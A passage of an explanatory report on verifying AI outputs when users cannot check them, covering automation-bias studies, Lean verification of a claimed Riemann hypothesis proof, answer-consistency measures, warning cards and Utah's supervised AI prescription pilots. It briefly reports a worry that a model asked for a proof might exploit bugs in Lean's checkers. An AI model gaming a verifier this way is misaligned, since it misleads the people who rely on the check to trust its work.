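Joint errors rise and then fall as the machine improves. The useless machine does no harm because the recruiter ignores it. This depends on Dell'Acqua's simplifying assumption that effort always leads to the right decision. If recruiters could err despite making an effort, the useless machine would look worse and the very good one better by comparison, though joint errors could still peak in between.

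Dell'Acqua then tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a job that needed mathematical skill. The applications were based on data about real people whose skill had been measured, so the recruiters' judgements could be checked. Recruiters got advice from a perfect, a good or a weaker AI, or no advice, and knew which kind they had. Those with better AI spent less time and effort on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with weaker AI. The effect came from experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when they had better AI.

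The experiment is good evidence that the accuracy paradox can occur among professionals with an incentive to be right, but not that it usually does. The AI was not a language model, and chatbot users rarely know how accurate their model is. Experienced recruiters also had trouble with the perfect AI partly because they relied on their own judgment when they should have followed it, which is nearly the opposite of paying too little attention.

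People may miss errors even when they mean to keep checking. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites well-established findings that people watching for a signal detect it less reliably when it is rarer and when they have been watching for longer. Someone who has read a hundred sound letters in a row is therefore more likely to miss an error in the next one.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (a working paper unrelated to the medical study of the same name), the legal scholars Li, Yi and Chen (2025) use "accuracy paradox" in a wider sense. They argue that regulators treat accuracy as the main remedy for hallucinations, and cite guidance from British, Swedish and EU data protection authorities. In their view, the EU's AI Act and its laws on data protection and online platforms encourage developers to optimise for surface correctness, while American rules are more flexible but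 too fragmented to make up for this. They also argue that the more authoritative a system seems, the more people rely on it uncritically, and the less anyone notices the harms that accuracy doesn't measure. For instance, a chatbot can steer a user with only true statements, or give millions of people the same view of a disputed question.

Li, Yi and Chen don't oppose making models more accurate. Their point about true but manipulative statements is convincing, because no one could detect such statements from an accuracy score. They also argue that accuracy leads people to trust models too much, but they haven't measured this, and higher accuracy could instead reduce excessive trust. If people already believe a model is right 90% of the time, raising its accuracy from 70% to 90% makes their belief correct.

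### How strong automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

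| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Explanations may not fix this. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

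Other studies found much milder effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found the purest form of automation bias in only about 7% of pathology cases, and AI improved performance overall. In the trial with kidney doctors, wrong suggestions almost never led doctors to abandon a correct answer. They had answered on their own first, which may have protected them, since *Trusting the Tool* notes that deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion reduces over-reliance.

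*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found the bias had used online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to hurry, so some of what looks like excessive trust may be a lack of interest. The tenant has more reason to care than an online worker but no more knowledge of housing law, and in that respect the studies of laypeople are a closer match than those of experts.

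Premise 8 therefore fails. Experts often notice errors in their own field, though less reliably than they think. Laypeople who could check an answer often don't, especially when checking takes effort or the model has been right for a while. People who cannot check notice only errors that are visible on the surface. Training on human ratings can remove even those signs of error, as it did for the evaluators who approved more wrong answers after such training.

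### Relying on what one cannot check

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and not only with spreadsheets. A tenant who could not have found the right statute may be able to read it once a model has identified it. In the rheumatology trial, students accepted the model's correct diagnosis of a rare disease that nobody in the control group had identified. For many questions, people can benefit from a model's answers even when they could not have found those answers themselves.

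People also routinely rely on experts they can't check. Few patients can evaluate a diagnosis, but it is still reasonable for them to see doctors. Their trust rests on more than the doctor's confident manner. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point to professional oaths and their legal counterparts, to warranties, and to the separation of doctors from pharmacies, which stops doctors from profiting on the drugs they prescribe. A chatbot's advice has fewer such safeguards so far, so the comparison justifies relying on a model only to the extent that similar safeguards apply to it.

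The best argument for using a model one can't check is that working without it may be worse. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people who answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5's help got 51% right, almost the same as the model alone. When people departed from the advice of either of the two models tested, their answers were right only 33% of the time, against 39% for the models' answers. But online workers without specialist knowledge had scored about 35% on similar questions by themselves, so the people in the experiment were probably better off with the model even though they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

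Whether these users should rely on a model also depends on their alternatives. In the British medical trial, people who used a search engine or a health website named relevant conditions more often than people who used a chatbot. A tenant who can call a free advice line should compare the model with the adviser, while one with nobody to ask should compare it with a guess. If the model gets 10% of questions about leases wrong and a well-meaning friend gets 30% wrong, the tenant should normally prefer the model, even without knowing which of its answers are wrong. That would change if the model's rare mistakes did much more harm than the friend's, or if the friend knew when to say "ask a lawyer". The tenant needs an error rate for questions like their own, and people who can't recognise errors can't work one out from experience.

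## What can take the place of checking the answer

Someone who can't judge an answer may still be able to check, for example, whether a computer has accepted a proof, whether the model gives the same answer twice, or who will be liable if the answer is wrong. These checks can partly replace an expert's judgment, but each misses some errors that an expert would catch.

### Outputs that come with a check

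The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood ones. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. There was no paper to read, as Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), only 17 million lines of Lean code for a computer to check. Nobody could have read them in a day, but by the next day Lean's users had certified that the proof was correct.

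The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks behind this verdict. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts review.)

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched exactly.
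4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof file.

Only the first check requires a mathematician's judgement, and it covers a statement and its definitions rather than 17 million lines of argument. Everyone else can rely on the result without following the proof.

But someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

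That slip would do little harm, because Lean would reject any attempt to prove the statement. A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the formal version covered only exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept a proof of that special case, which Fermat could already prove in the seventeenth century.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its formal statement predated the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described it, so nobody could have shaped it to suit Alpöge's code. Other statements are much harder to vet. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. A recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked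 the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptions to the general pattern.

Of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who hears only that a paper was "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

The programs that check proofs can also have bugs. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers, and some people worried that a model asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead, as Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026). Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen a model do this without being asked. He wrote a checker that has been proven, assuming set theory, never to accept a false proof. It was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

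Running a program is a weaker check, because a test covers only the cases someone tries. Even professional tests miss problems, since maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed them. A proof can cover every possible input, as it does for Breitner's checker, but someone first has to write down exactly what the program should do, which is much harder for a shop's website than for a proof checker.

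For factual questions, the usual aid is a link to a source, which Doshi-Velez and Glassman's *Contextual Evaluation of AI* mentions as an established form of validation. The tenant can open the statute and look for the sentence the model quoted, which exposes invented laws and misquotations. But even if the quotation is genuine, another section may contain an exception that the tenant doesn't know to look for. And if nobody opens the link, it may only make a wrong answer more credible.

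### Asking the model again

When a question can't be stated as a theorem, such as "Should I sign this lease?", users can look for signs of uncertainty in the model's behaviour. Scoring rules that reward abstention would encourage developers to make models express uncertainty more often, but they wouldn't change the models people already use.

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared four signals in 16 models on six benchmarks. They asked models how confident they were, repeated the same question, reworded it, or put a harmless sentence in front of it. For example, a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace came after the sentence "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." An answer that the model really has grounds for should survive such a distraction. They call the last measure cross-contextual consistency, or C3:

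C3 = 1 − D

Here D is the distance, from 0 to 1, between the model's answers with and without the extra sentences. They collected 30 answers of each type for every question. Suppose a model says "three months" in 27 of 30 plain attempts and in 15 of 30 attempts with a distraction, and otherwise says "one month". If D is the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match, it is 12/30, or 0.4, and C3 is 0.6. (Wu and colleagues mainly used a more elaborate distance that also works for long texts.)

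The table shows how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones, where guessing gives 50%.

| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Same question repeated | Question reworded | Harmless sentence added (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (SVAMP) | 53% | 86% | 84% | 92% |
| Long factual texts (FActScore) | 50% | 86% | 83% | 87% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 53% | 81% | 78% | 85% |
| Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | 49% | 79% | 77% | 82% |
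| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 54% | 64% | 63% | 72% |
| High-school statistics (MMLU) | 50% | 58% | 55% | 60% |

Stated confidence was almost useless for spotting errors. On SimpleQA, its calibration error was 78 percentage points, compared with 17 for C3. This result may understate how well stated confidence works in the newest models, because the main comparison left out models that reason at length.

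Most of the benefit came from asking the same question again. C3 beat plain repetition by 1.5 to 8 points, while rewording did slightly worse than repetition on every benchmark. Wu and colleagues think rewording did worse because it can change the meaning of the question. For example, a tenant who asks about the notice period and then about the earliest possible moving date may get two different answers that are both right. As written, the C3 formula gives a perfect score to a model that is evenly split between two answers both with and without the distraction, so a user should also check whether the answers within each set agree.

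A tenant can roughly check whether a model's answer is consistent by asking the question in five new conversations, each starting with a different harmless remark. Suppose a model gets 90% of lease questions right, and gives the same answer all five times for 90% of the questions it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
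| Same answer five times | 81 | 4 | 4.7% |
| Answers differ | 9 | 6 | 40% |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate what the method can do. The tenant learns which 15 questions to take elsewhere, and the error rate on the rest falls by about half, though four of the ten errors still go undetected.

Repeating the question misses these errors because agreement is evidence of a right answer only if wrong answers tend to vary, as the three invented birthdays did. But if a notice period changed last year and nearly all the training text gives the old one, the model may repeat it every time. Wu and colleagues found a significant cluster of consistently wrong answers in high-school statistics, the benchmark on which C3 did worst. They suspect that the models share misconceptions from training. If so, a second model may well repeat the first one's mistake, and a debate between the two would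 help only if one of them had the right answer.

### Warnings and checks at the moment of use

Most chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller warnings work better for health questions. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group, of 116 people, saw only the standard line. The other four read cards, each describing a risk, with an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. The cards covered either general or health-specific risks, with or without an account of how language models work.

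The cards reduced trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Health-specific cards reduced it more than general ones, and explaining how the models work had no clear effect. However, people who read the cards felt no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. They averaged 3.85, compared with 3.97 for the group with the standard line, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

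The effect also depended on the reader and the task. People who knew more about AI were more confident in their decisions after reading the cards than similar people who had seen only the standard line. Among people who knew less, the cards reduced trust in chatbots but did not increase confidence. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions. For emotional companionship, people preferred the chatbot whether or not they had read the cards.

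Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, so their experiment can't show whether anyone would have made better decisions. Some correction seems justified, because without the cards, trust was highest among the people who understood chatbots least. But a general warning lowers trust in right and wrong answers alike. It could even lead a tenant to rely on a friend who is wrong more often than the model.

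Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue that tests before release can reveal problems but can't justify confidence in a model that passes. Nobody can list in advance all the documents that people will ask a model to summarise, and a good summary for one reader may be a bad one for another. They conclude that developers should design software that helps users check each output as they use it. Email programs already do this when they mark a message as possible spam and leave the decision to the reader.

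Omissions are a particular danger in summaries because readers can't see what is missing. Doshi-Velez and Glassman suggest one remedy, a second summary of what the first left out. If a summary of a lease omits the clause on pets, a line such as "also contains rules on pets and bicycles" would alert a tenant with a dog. They acknowledge that the second summary could also be wrong, and they did not test their design ideas.

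This approach makes good use of what users know. The tenant is the best judge of whether pets matter, but still can't tell whether the clause is enforceable.

### People who check for the user

When users don't know enough to check a model's answers, other people can check for them. A trial with ordinary users before release can expose faults that exams miss, as the British trial of medical chatbots did. But trials take time, and the models in the British trial were out of date by the time it was published.

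Staged supervision continues the test while people use the product. Utah allows companies to try out AI in regulated professions for a limited time under state oversight. One pilot lets an app from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for adults with acne that is not severe, at prices that start at $4.99 a month according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The app can choose only from approved treatments for the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

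- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
- In the third stage, physicians review a sample each week.

The state's own account, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, differs in some details. In this account, two physicians must approve each prescription at first. A company can apply for lighter review only after physicians have agreed with the AI in at least 95% of cases and the AI has never missed a case that its rules exclude.

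These stages catch common errors but often miss rare ones. If an error affects a share p of patients, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 patients, that chance is still 5% when p is 3%, so seeing no errors in the first stage doesn't rule out a serious error in one patient out of 40. Seeing none among 600 patients would rule out, at the same 5% threshold, error rates above about 0.5%. If physicians later review a tenth of the prescriptions, they have a one-in-ten chance of seeing a given error. If the AI makes the same error 20 times, they have an 88% chance of seeing it at least once, but by then patients have already received the wrong drug.

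Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of safety. Nolla says clinicians agree with more than 96% of its app's recommendations. But a physician who sees the recommendation first may accept it too readily, and physicians disagree with one another. In *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore expects companies to publish the AI's disagreement rate next to the rate between human reviewers. A 4% disagreement rate between the AI and physicians is reassuring if two physicians differ in 10% of cases, but not if they differ in 1%.

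In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend an earlier pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The state refused on the grounds that a physician was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

Utah has also tightened that pilot's rules. Doctronic could originally move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250. Under the old rule, a good record with common medicines could have hidden a bad one with rarer medicines.

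Outside auditors can look for errors that the company has missed or doesn't want to find. In Utah, independent firms and academic health organisations review the AI's decisions and try to break its safeguards. They can discover that an app ignored a patient's answer, but they can't tell from a log of decisions that the answer was false. Nolla's app, for instance, must turn away pregnant patients, and presumably has to rely on patients to say whether they are pregnant.

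Liability gives a company a reason to prevent errors that its customers can't recognise. Every prescription in Utah's pilots goes out under a physician's licence, patients can sue for malpractice, and companies must have insurance or enough money to cover claims. But patients can claim only if they discover the harm and connect it to the prescription, and a small loss is seldom worth a lawsuit. The state may also cap the penalties for breaking its rules, which weakens the incentive somewhat but doesn't affect patients' own claims. Utah cannot waive federal approval, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the acne app is a medical device that needs it.

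Schemes like this cover few of the questions people ask a general chatbot, but an individual can still apply Utah's principle for choosing pilots to a single question. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to allow a pilot when a wrong answer would do more harm and when that harm would be harder to undo.

### A decision for someone who cannot check

A tenant who pays 672 euros a month wants to move out and isn't sure how much notice to give. A model and a well-meaning friend will both answer for free. A professional adviser costs 60 euros, including the time for the appointment. Suppose the model is wrong about 10% of such questions, the friend about 30% and the adviser about 2%. For each of them,

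expected cost = price + chance of error × cost of an error

The cost of an error depends on whether the tenant can still correct it. If the notice is too short and nobody realises until moving day, the tenant owes three more months' rent, or 2,016 euros. If the tenant sends the notice early enough to learn of the mistake from the landlord's reply, a corrected notice limits the loss to one month's rent. For comparison, the table includes a letter asking for a repair, where a mistake means writing again, which takes 30 euros' worth of the tenant's time.

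| Decision | Cost of an error | Model | Friend | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair letter | €30 | €3 | €9 | €61 |
| Notice sent early | €672 | €67 | €202 | €73 |
| Notice sent at the last moment | €2,016 | €202 | €605 | €100 |

The model is a better choice than the friend in every case. The adviser is worth the 60 euros only when an error would cost more than 750 euros, because the adviser's error rate is 8 percentage points lower than the model's.

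The tenant doesn't know that the model is wrong 10% of the time, but can work out how accurate it would have to be. With 2,016 euros at stake, the model matches the adviser only if it is wrong on no more than about 5% of such questions. A tenant with no evidence from a trial or an audit that the error rate is that low should pay for the adviser.

Asking the model the same question five times helps. With the invented figures from earlier, five matching answers reduce the chance of error to 4.7% and the expected cost at the last moment to 95 euros, compared with 100 for seeing the adviser. If the answers differ, the expected cost rises to about 806 euros, and the tenant should see the adviser. But a 5-euro difference is too small to rely on, because a recent change in the law could lead the model to give the same wrong answer every time. A tenant with only 500 euros in savings should pay the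 adviser even if the calculation slightly favours the model, because they could cover a 60-euro fee but not a loss of 2,016 euros.

Sending the notice early helps more than asking again. It reduces the expected cost of relying on the model from 202 euros to 67, and the tenant can do it without knowing housing law.
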